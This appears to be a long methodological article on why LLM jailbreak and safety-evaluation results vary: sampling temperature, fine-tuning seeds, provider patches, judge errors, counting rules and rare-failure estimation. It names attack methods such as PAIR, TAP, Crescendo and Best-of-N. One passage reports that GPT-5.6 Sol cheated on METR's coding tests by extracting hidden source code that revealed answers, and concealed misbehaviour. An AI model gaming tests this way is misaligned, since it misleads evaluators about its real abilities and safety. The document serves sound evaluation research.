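Higher temperatures made the labels less stable but did not make the models more harmful overall. The share of fully harmful answers was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because some of the text no longer made sense. Fraser and colleagues found the opposite in models based on Llama, which were somewhat more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0. They found no clear effect in models based on Mistral. A developer therefore can't assume that one temperature is the worst case and test only at that one.

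Larsen's models are small by current standards, and larger or commercial ones may be more consistent. The study also used only plain requests, without attacks. Attacks push a model towards the boundary between refusing and answering, so a jailbreak suite could well be less stable than these figures indicate.

### When the model changes between tests

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can weaken its refusals even if all the examples are harmless. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers. They did each training run five times with different random seeds and saved a version after each of five passes through the data. Together with a side experiment, this produced 150 versions, which they tested on SORRY-Bench, a suite of 440 unsafe requests.

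Fine-tuning on these datasets made the models more willing to fulfil unsafe requests in every case, so the main finding held across seeds, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, at temperature 0.7, a model fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that gap came from randomness in the answers, since retesting the same version of the model also gave different scores.

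Randomness in training differs from randomness in answers because the released model keeps the effects of its training. If an unlucky training seed makes the model more harmful, the failures are genuine, and users will encounter them at the same rate as testers. The seed matters only for explaining the failures. A developer who changed the training data and saw the score rise from 73% to 82% could easily blame the new data when a different seed would have had the same effect.

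A team that tests someone else's model may not know when the model has changed. After Chao and colleagues published the prompts behind their results, the success rate of one attack on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. A popular role-playing prompt worked on 90% of requests with Vicuna and on none with the GPT models, and the researchers suspected a patch against that prompt too.

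Silent patches can make a genuine failure look flaky. Suppose a test that uses one of the published prompts fails for weeks and then starts to pass, although the team has changed nothing. Someone who doesn't know about the patch may conclude that the test was always unreliable and trust its next failure less. The pass is also weak evidence that the model has become safer in general. A patch may block only the published wording, and another attack in the same benchmark succeeded on 78% of requests with GPT-4.

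Providers can also intervene while a test is under way. When Fraser and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the company warned them that it had flagged their account for generating political campaign material. The likely cause was 10 questions about promoting political beliefs, so the researchers dropped those and continued with the remaining 430. The fine-tuned versions of this model were also less harmful than the original, which suggested that OpenAI was applying safety measures the researchers could not see.

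Even an open model can give different results on different servers. Chao and colleagues compared models on their own machines with the same models at Together AI, a company that runs models for customers. Attack success rates differed by at most 1 to 3 percentage points, or one to three of the benchmark's 100 requests. That could still decide whether a model is released under a rule that blocks any rate above 2%. The benchmark's public rankings therefore record when each test took place and whether the model ran locally.

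Chao and colleagues considered the randomness from GPU calculations usually negligible, while Larsen found label changes in 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0. Both can be right, because opposite changes cancel out in the overall rate. If 20 requests go from safe to harmful and 20 others do the reverse, the attack success rate stays the same, but the team has 20 new failures to investigate. People who read the list of failed prompts will see far more flakiness than managers who see only the total.

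### Agents, broken environments and runs that do not count

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Small differences between runs have more chances to affect the result over many steps than in a single answer. If two runs have a 1% chance of diverging at each of 50 steps, they will take the same steps throughout only about 60% of the time.

An agent test also needs an environment, such as a simulated company network, and that environment can fail. A website may not load, a program may be missing, or the task may run out of time. The team then has to decide whether to drop a run that did not properly test the model, repeat it, or count it as a pass or a failure.

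How a team counts runs that end without a usable answer can change the result more than any change of seed. If 40 of the 500 runs in the earlier suite ended this way and 15 others gave harmful answers, the attack success rate would be 3.0% with the 40 counted as safe, 3.3% with them dropped and 11% with them counted as harmful. Retrying them would also give about 3.3% if the missing answers resemble the rest.

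A time limit on a jailbreak test will cut off harmful answers more often than refusals, because a refusal is usually short and a full set of harmful instructions can be long. Dropping the runs that time out therefore makes the model look safer than it is. A team can guard against this by deciding how to count those runs before it sees the results, and by reporting how many there were.

METR (2026), an independent tester of AI models, ran into an extreme case of this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The test had more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

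GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
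|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three figures robust and relied instead on other test scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also thought the wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats, so the number of doubtful runs depends partly on the test itself.

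METR was measuring ability, and cheating interferes with that measurement. In a safety suite, cheating may be the behaviour the test is meant to detect, and METR listed it among the model's undesirable tendencies, along with concealing misbehaviour. A team that automatically deletes every run where an agent broke its environment's rules will delete genuine failures along with the broken tests.

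## How errors by the judge create false alarms and missed failures

A safety suite counts the judge's labels, so a labeling mistake can change the result just as a change in the model can. The team gets a false alarm when the judge labels a harmless answer harmful, and reviewers will probably never see a harmful answer that the judge labels safe.

### Four kinds of judge

A keyword judge searches each answer for phrases typical of a refusal and treats an answer without one as a successful attack. The version in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 phrases and ignores answers shorter than 10 characters. Keyword judges are free and instant, and they always give the same answer the same label. But they miss successful attacks when the answer apologises and then complies, and they count refusals in unusual words as successful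 attacks.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort answers into harmful and safe. Meta's Llama Guard is a widely used example. A prompted judge is a general language model, such as GPT-4, given the request, the answer and written instructions on what to count as harmful. Prompted judges can apply a detailed definition of harm, but their own safety training can interfere with their judging. Chao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B often refused to act as a judge, and *ADVERSA* (2026) suggests that judges with safety training may score too cautiously and undercount jailbreaks.

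People are the usual standard for the other three, but human labeling is slow and expensive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, spent $2,500 on labels for 1,361 answers, or about $1.80 each. Their automated judge could score a dozen attacks on 313 requests for less than a dollar in total.

Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples, including 100 harmless exchanges chosen because they resemble harmful ones. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

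| Judge | Kind | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Keyword | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench | Classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | Classifier | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Classifier | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | Prompted model | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | Prompted model | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The published rates imply that about 110 of the 300 answers were harmful. A judge that labelled every answer safe would therefore have agreed with the experts 63% of the time, compared with 56% for the keyword judge. The first Llama Guard raised the fewest false alarms, but it missed most of the harmful answers.

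### From 1,000 answers to 47 flags

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and 20 of them (2%) are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 18 harmful answers and about 29 harmless ones, and passes two harmful answers as safe. Only 18 of the 47 or so flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 38%.

The measured attack success rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. With this judge, a model that never gave a harmful answer would score about 3%, so a release gate set at 2% would usually block it. In the earlier jailbreak suite example, the judge labelled 15 of 500 answers harmful. This judge would be expected to do the same if all 500 were harmless.

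False flags also make real improvements look small. If the developers halve the true rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 4.7% to 3.9%.

Llama 3 70B, the best judge in the table, would seem to do even worse. If 2% of answers were harmful, it would flag about 19 harmful answers and 114 harmless ones, so only 14% of its flags would be correct. That share is probably too low, because many answers in a real suite are plain refusals, which are easier to label than the harmless lookalikes in the test.

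### Inconsistency and bias

A judge can be inconsistent, giving the same answer different labels from one run to the next, or biased, giving it the same wrong label every time. A team can reduce inconsistency by running the judge several times on each answer and taking the majority label, but this does not reduce bias. The table shows the results of taking the majority of three runs for each of the 1,000 answers above.

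| Method | Flags | Genuine flags | False flags | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 47 | 18 | 29 | 2 |
| Majority of three, errors random | 22 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| Majority of three, errors always the same | 47 | 18 | 29 | 2 |

Repeating the judgment and taking the majority label can also make errors more frequent. If a judge labels a particular harmless answer harmful 60% of the time, the majority label from three runs will be wrong 65% of the time, and the majority label from 101 runs will be wrong almost always. More runs only help identify the label the judge usually gives, and that label may be wrong.

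Larsen's data show signs of both faults. The first judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku at temperature 1, labeled two identical answers differently in 0.44% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, disagreed with Claude on 10.9% of 35,005 answers from the same two models.

Those disagreements were one-sided. In 940 cases, Claude labelled an answer as full compliance and the Llama judge labelled it as a refusal. The reverse happened six times. Equal random errors by both judges would have produced similar numbers in each direction, so the judges probably applied different standards. The rate of full compliance was 8.3% according to Claude and 5.6% according to the Llama judge. Without human labels, there is no way to tell which rate was more accurate.

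### When ten verdicts must agree

Monteuuis and colleagues dealt with inconsistency by counting an attack as successful only if the judge's *k* verdicts were all "harmful". Their four attacks were Best-of-N, PAIR and TAP (which both use a second language model to rewrite the request), and Crescendo (which leads up to the request over several turns of conversation).

The five target models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Two versions of Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, served as judges.

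Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same (PAIR, TAP, then Best-of-N), so a study that only ranks attacks may not need the extra verdicts.

The researchers concluded that a single verdict overstates attack success by 12 to 24 points, but their results don't establish this. Requiring more harmful verdicts can only lower the measured rate, whether or not the first verdict was right. If a judge correctly labels a harmful answer 90% of the time, that answer will get ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time. Some of the drop may therefore be genuine failures that the stricter rule discarded. The study had no human labels to separate these from false alarms.

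With the judge's temperature at 0, ten verdicts gave exactly the same success rate as one. This shows that the judge was consistent, but a badly biased judge would have been too. It also suggests that the judge labelled one saved answer ten times, because some labels would presumably have changed if the model had written a new answer each time at the study's usual temperature of 0.5. The repeated verdicts therefore seem to measure the judge's reliability, although the paper also presents them as a test of whether a jailbreak works reliably.

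The paper contradicts itself on the effect of the judge's temperature. Its introduction says that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 points, but its results show the success rate falling by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall, from 86% to 32% for Crescendo, came under the ten-verdict rule. The results are more plausible, because a more random judge is less likely to give ten identical verdicts. If each verdict on the flagged answers had a 9% chance of being "safe", that alone would reduce the rate from 86% to about 32%.

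The exact figures are uncertain because it is unclear whether the study used 10 prompts or 1,000. Nearly all the published percentages are even numbers, as they would be with 50 runs (10 prompts with five seeds each). With 50 independent runs, a success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, and runs that share a prompt are not fully independent. The study covered only open models and one family of classifiers, so other judges may be more or less consistent.

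### Empty jailbreaks

Many early jailbreak studies counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success. One claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They called these empty jailbreaks, because the model complies but gives the attacker nothing useful.

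To measure the problem, the researchers collected answers to 60 requests under 17 attacks. One of the four models had no safety training left, which ensured that some answers would be harmful. Five people scored each answer, and the researchers compared the median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the scores of nine automated judges.

On average, keyword matching scored answers 0.48 higher than human raters did, and a judge prompted only to check whether the model had refused scored them 0.35 higher. OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.16 lower. The HarmBench classifier and the researchers' own StrongREJECT judge were within about 0.02 of the human average. These two judges also had the smallest typical errors on individual answers, at 0.08 to 0.09, so their averages were not close just because large errors cancelled out.

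StrongREJECT asks a language model whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. An answer that complies enthusiastically but contains no information gets a score of 0.

Empty jailbreaks are common partly because attacks that overcome refusals also tend to make models less capable. When the researchers applied the attacks to harmless exam questions, GPT-4o tended to do worse with the attacks that were best at preventing refusals.

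Whether a jailbreak that produces useless output counts as a false alarm depends on what the suite is for. A fraudulent text message too clumsy to deceive anyone is little use to a criminal, but it shows that the model's refusal training failed. A more capable successor with the same weakness might write a convincing one. The team has to decide what counts as harm before measuring a judge's errors, because the same judge can be accurate under one definition and biased under the other.

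### Why some judges do little better than chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on the kind of text that attacks produce. The researchers gave four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They used plain requests and four kinds of attack. They then used a version of StrongREJECT to select answers that looked harmful, and people scored 6,642 of these from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted a score of 3 or more as harmful, even if the instructions in the answer would not have worked.

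The researchers then compared four other judges with the human labels on 2,746 answers. Half of the answers were harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests, and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's answers. Making a judge stricter or more lenient did not solve the problem. One judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

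StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals, so every harmless answer in the test was one that it had wrongly flagged. An ordinary suite includes those refusals, so these figures don't mean that half its labels are wrong. Suppose a judge correctly labels 950 plain refusals out of 1,000 answers and labels the other 50 at random. It will be right 97.5% of the time but useless for the answers that matter most. The study is therefore better evidence of whether a second judge can sort out the first judge's flags than of how accurate the labels are across a whole suite.

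Probably only about 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were genuine, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives the percentages the wrong way round, as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are more likely to be right, because the paper also reports that labels became rarer as the scores rose from harmless to harmful.

A panel of judges did not help much either, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. At least three of the four judges were each right no more than 30% of the time when all the others mislabelled an answer. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, but probably not most, because the researchers agreed with the hired labellers 95% of the time in a check of 90 labelling assignments.

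The researchers suggest several remedies:

- Collect several flagged answers to each request before concluding that the model is vulnerable. This matters most for attacks such as Best-of-N, which they ran up to 10,000 times per request. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers at random has a 95% chance of flagging at least one in 100.
- Multiply the attack success rate by the share of flags that are genuine. After this correction, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful in one comparison.
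- Use requests that are easier to judge. Their ReliableBench collection keeps 41 of the 100 requests and raises average accuracy to 70%, from 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures).
- Test new judges on hard cases. Their JudgeStressTest collection contains 971 answers that at most one judge labelled correctly.

Multiplying by the share of genuine flags leaves out the harmful answers that the judge missed, so in the worked example it gives 1.8% instead of 2%. That share also depends on how common harmful answers are, so a team has to measure it again for each model and attack. A suite that keeps only the easier requests, dropping every topic on which judges struggle, may give steadier results, but it will not detect a model that becomes worse at refusing to write subtle propaganda. The 70% is probably optimistic, since the researchers chose the 41 requests by how accurately the same judges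 had labelled them.

### How an answer's style affects its label

Judges respond to how an answer sounds as well as what it contains. According to Schwinn and colleagues, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in 2025 that starting an answer with an apology could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. Other work from the same year found that small changes in style made judges miss substantially more harmful answers. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) described false alarms, in which classifiers flag answers that sound harmful but that the model has deliberately made useless.

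Some classifiers flag an answer partly because the request was malicious, while other judges check whether the answer completes the harmful task. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that, on attacks that hide a request in computer code, the success rates measured by these two approaches differed by up to 40 percentage points, with each approach giving the higher rate in some cases.

A change in a model's phrasing can look like a change in its safety. If a new version begins every answer with "I'm sorry", a judge that detects refusals by keyword may find almost no harmful answers, even if the rest of each answer is the same as before. This error is particularly dangerous because people are unlikely to investigate test results that have just improved.

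### Correcting the measured rate

A team that knows its judge's error rates can estimate the true share of harmful answers. Let *t* be that share and *p* the share that the judge flags. Let *H* be the share of harmful answers that it catches and *F* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then

*p* = *tH* + (1 − *t*)*F*, so *t* = (*p* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*).

In the worked example, this gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.9 − 0.03) = 2%, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

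*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in *H* and *F*, which the team has to estimate from human-labelled answers. If people label 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers, the interval in the worked example runs from 0 to about 4.8%, too wide to tell whether the model meets a 2% gate. With 2,000 harmless answers, it narrows to about 0.3% to 3.9%. Labelling more harmful answers would barely help, because when harmful answers are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false flags. The paper recommends a small pilot to decide how many answers of each kind to label.

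The correction works badly with a weak judge. It divides by *H* − *F*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The closer this difference is to 0, the more the division magnifies small errors in the other numbers. The result can even be negative if the judge happens to flag a smaller share of answers than its usual false-flag rate.

Correcting for the judge's errors can also mislead a team that reuses the same error rates for two models. Suppose a new version is exactly as harmful as the old one, but its writing style raises the judge's false-flag rate from 3% to 5%. The measured rate of harmful answers rises to 6.7%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 4.3%, so harmful answers seem to have more than doubled.

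*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this, though with exam questions rather than harmful requests. On biology questions, one judge's *H* − *F* was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Comparisons on this subject that shared error rates across models could pick the wrong model as the more accurate with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately on each model before sharing any between them. Another method, which uses human labels from each model under test, performed better in his simulations but requires more labelling.

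Even a perfect correction applies only to the total. The team can learn from it that about 18 of the 47 flags are genuine, but someone still has to find out which ones.

### What false flags teach reviewers

In the worked example, 62% of the flags that reviewers read are false. The sellers of the bug-finding tool discussed earlier found that users easily came to ignore it when more than 30% of its warnings were false. Reviewers of a safety suite may be more patient because a missed failure could do more harm, but flags can also be harder to check, since reviewers may have to decide whether an answer about chemistry or computer security would help an attacker.

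A biased judge can lead reviewers to ignore a whole category of flags. If it flags the same harmless essays about propaganda every night, reviewers will reasonably learn to skip those flags. When a later version of the model answers the same requests with real propaganda, the flags will look no different.

An inconsistent judge can make a genuine failure look like a fluke. Suppose it labels a harmful answer harmful 60% of the time. A reviewer who runs the judge again has a 40% chance of seeing the label change to "safe" and may dismiss the failure as flakiness. The team can avoid this by saving the original answer and having a person read it.

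### Checking passes as well as failures

Reviewers who read only the flagged answers can find the false flags, but not the harmful answers that the judge passed. Schwinn and colleagues paid people to label only flagged answers, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. Their study can therefore show that judges overstate attack success, but not how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

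To estimate both kinds of error, people also need to label a random sample of passes, and that sample may need to be large. In the worked example, only two of the 953 passed answers are harmful, so a reviewer who reads 100 of them has about a 20% chance of finding at least one. Even if the reviewer reads 300 and finds none, up to about 1% of the passes, or nine or ten answers, could still be harmful at the 95% confidence level. The judge would then have caught only about 65% of the harmful answers instead of 90%.

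A team can find missed failures faster by reading more of the passed answers that a second judge flagged or that concern especially dangerous topics. It must then give those answers less weight in the estimate, or it will overestimate the judge's error rate. It can also test the judge on answers already known to be harmful, perhaps from a model without safety training. But such answers may be more explicit, and so easier to catch, than those of the model under test.

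The people who label the sample should not know what the judge decided. For *Depth, Not Breadth*, one of the researchers labelled 100 answers with every judge's verdict hidden. Hiding the verdicts is especially important when reviewers have seen many false flags, because they may expect the next one to be false too. Mixing flagged and passed answers together makes reviewers judge each answer by what it says.

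## How to count a harmful answer that appears only sometimes

If a model gives one harmful answer in ten tries at the same prompt, and a human reviewer agrees with the judge's label, that answer counts as a real failure even though the other nine were safe. Running the prompt more times shows how often the model gives such answers. The main exception is a test with the wrong settings, such as a missing system prompt, because users may never encounter the model in that state.

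Repeating a prompt helps measure how often it produces a harmful answer, but ten tries give only a rough estimate. If one of the ten answers is harmful, the best estimate of the failure rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 45%.

Larsen's stability index cannot replace this rate, because a model that complies 20 times out of 20 gets the same perfect score as one that always refuses.

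### Three counting rules

Let *p* be the per-prompt failure rate, and suppose that the tries are independent. There are three common ways to summarise what happens over several tries:

- The mean is the expected share of tries that fail, which is *p*.
- The all-of-*k* rule counts a failure only if all *k* tries fail, which happens with probability *p*ᵏ.
- The any-of-*N* rule counts a failure if at least one of *N* tries fails, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

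If a model has a probability *p* of 0.1 of giving a harmful answer to a prompt, then over ten independent tries the mean rate of harmful answers is 10%, the chance that all ten are harmful is one in ten billion, and the chance that at least one is harmful is about 65%.

| Per-prompt failure rate | All of 10 | Any of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically 0 | 10% |
| 10% | one in ten billion | 65% |
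| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | practically 100% |
| 99% | 90% | practically 100% |

A prompt rarely counts as a failure under the all-of-ten rule unless it produces a harmful answer nearly every time. The any-of-ten rule counts a prompt that fails half the time almost as often as one that always fails.

### Why equal averages can hide unequal risk

A suite's score is the average failure rate over its prompts, and two suites with the same score can behave very differently. Suppose the first suite has 100 prompts that each fail 5% of the time, and the second has 10 prompts that fail 50% of the time and 90 that never fail. Both suites score 5%. After 20 tries at every prompt, about 64% of the prompts in the first suite have failed at least once, compared with 10% in the second.

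The all-of-*k* rule reverses the ranking of the two suites. With three tries, the expected share of failed prompts is 0.0125% in the first suite and 1.25% in the second, so the second looks 100 times worse.

The first suite's failures are also much easier to mistake for flakiness, even though the model it tests would eventually answer more of the harmful requests. A single run of either suite produces about five failures. If an engineer reruns those five prompts, all five will pass about 77% of the time in the first suite, compared with about 3% in the second.

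The mean alone isn't enough to work out an any-of-*N* figure. Putting 5% into the formula gives 64% for both suites, which is right for the first and more than six times too high for the second. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of reasoning tasks, shows more generally that when success rates differ between questions, using the mean can overstate the share solved within *k* tries. Extra successes on a question the model has already solved don't increase that share.

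Something similar happens with real prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of temperature and related settings, collecting 49 answers per request under each. The average success rate on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, which a team tracking only the average would have missed. At higher temperatures, many requests succeeded less often, but more of them went from practically never succeeding to succeeding occasionally.

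### Should a failure have to repeat?

Some researchers count a jailbreak only if it works every time, while others count it if it works even once. Monteuuis and colleagues take the stricter view. They describe an attack with a published success rate of 80% whose prompt worked in only 5 of 10 attempts. They want scores that another laboratory can reproduce, which is hard if a study counts prompts that succeeded by luck. They also argue that a prompt that works reliably is more dangerous than one that works occasionally.

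That is true, all else being equal, but a prompt that works only occasionally can still do harm. An attacker whose prompt works 10% of the time needs ten tries on average, which a program can make in minutes. This is the main argument of those who count any success, including Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. That paper also found that a ranking based on one try may change with more tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a simple text-changing attack did worse than a more elaborate one on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

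When any harmful answer counts as a success, the score can only rise with the number of tries, so an any-of-*N* figure means little unless the researchers state *N*. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one attack scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first score in effect counted a success if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the second came from a single answer per request. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries.

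They also sent each of 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries but a different judge. Much of that method's apparent strength may therefore have come from the number of tries. Some of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83% is less alarming than it sounds.

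The two camps are largely answering different questions. Monteuuis and colleagues accept that counting any success suits an attacker who needs only one. Their own rule shows whether a prompt will work again for someone else, which matters for comparing attacks or choosing an example to debug. The any-of-*N* rule shows how many requests a person could get answered by trying each up to *N* times. The mean shows how many harmful answers to expect if people send each prompt once.

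The all-of-*k* rule is a poor choice for a release gate because it hides intermittent failures, as Chromium's rerun rule does. The mean suits minor harms, where the total number of bad answers matters most. The any-of-*N* rule suits harms where a single answer could be enough to cause serious harm, such as instructions for a dangerous weapon. *N* should then depend on how many times a user can realistically retry. A company that runs its own model may notice and block someone who sends the same harmful request 1,000 times, but nobody can do that once people have downloaded an open model.

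### Harmful answers that take thousands of tries

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, repeating each request 10,000 times per model, without any jailbreak. The table compares the share of requests that got a harmful answer in a single try at temperature 0 with the share that got at least one harmful answer across 10,000 tries at temperature 1.

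| Model | One try | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that tied after one try were ten points apart after 10,000 tries. Part of the increase could come from the change in temperature, but the share also kept rising with more tries at temperature 1.

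The judge's errors are a bigger worry, because false flags also accumulate over many tries. If the judge randomly flagged about one harmless answer in 32,000, that alone could produce the whole 27.1% for Phi-4. Angell and colleagues used a version of StrongREJECT, whose flags were mostly false in the study by Schwinn and colleagues, although those answers came mainly from jailbreak attacks. Because results differ so much between models, the judge's errors are probably not the whole explanation. Still, a team that uses the any-of-*N* rule with a large *N* needs people to read the flagged answers before it counts a prompt as failed.

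### Predicting the result of many tries from a few

Running every prompt 1,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER to predict the result from fewer tries. They assume that each request has its own fixed success rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. A small α means that many requests have success rates very close to zero.

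The inputs are simple: the number of tries at each request and how many of them the judge labelled harmful. SABER finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. Under the beta distribution, the share of requests with no success after *N* tries shrinks roughly in proportion to *N* to the power −α. If *A* is the attack success rate after *n* tries, the predicted rate after *N* tries is therefore

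1 − (1 − *A*)(*n*/*N*)^α.

Suppose that 60% of requests have succeeded at least once after 100 tries, and that α is 0.4. The predicted share still unanswered after 1,000 tries is 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%, so the predicted success rate is 84%. A larger α makes the rate climb faster. (One passage in the paper states the reverse, but the formula leaves no doubt.)

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as exact. The simpler method is inaccurate when successes are rare. A request that succeeds on average once in 200 tries has a 61% chance of no success in the first 100. The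 simpler method then predicts that it will never succeed, although it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. Some of the other predictions were easy because the attack had already succeeded on nearly every request. The average error also rose to 2.9 points when the researchers used only 40 of the 159 requests.

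The beta distribution gives every request some chance of producing a harmful answer, so SABER's prediction always approaches 100% with enough tries. In the earlier suite, where 90 prompts never produce a harmful answer, the true figure would stay at 10%. SABER also predicts how many requests the judge will flag, so if the judge makes many errors, the forecast can be very accurate about flags but wrong about how many requests produce harmful answers.

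*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a beta distribution in much the same way but spends more tries on the prompts that have succeeded least. This makes sense because the result of many tries depends almost entirely on the rarest successes. In simulations it helped greatly when a few prompts were much harder than the rest, though the researchers found the benefit hard to isolate in their real data. They state that they assume, as SABER does, that every try is an independent draw with the same chance of success. An attacker who reads each refusal and rewords the request breaks this assumption, probably to their own advantage.

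### Estimating very rare failures

If a prompt fails once in 10,000 tries, a team that runs it 500 times has a 95% chance of seeing no failure. Angell and colleagues address this with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collect answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

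For example, suppose the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000 for the real model and one in 10 for the unsafe version, and each individual harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely under the real model. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as 0.001 of a failure. That makes 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or one in 10,000, which is the real model's rate.

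In their tests, the method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It needs access to the model's internal numbers, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. Its estimate can also be far too low if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the real model gives.

The method also showed how much the failure rate depends on exact wording. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated rate for Llama 3.1 8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A rate measured on one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how often the model fails when users ask the same thing in their own words.

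In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the worst failure rate among many untested prompts. They measure the failure rate of each prompt in a small test, take the ten highest, and extend the trend. In their forecasting model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the worst failure rate by the same factor. Suppose the tenth-highest rate in a test of 1,000 prompts is 0.01% and the highest is 1%. These rates are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², so the exponent has halved. Halving it again gives a forecast of 10% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and halving it once more gives about 32% for the worst of 100,000.

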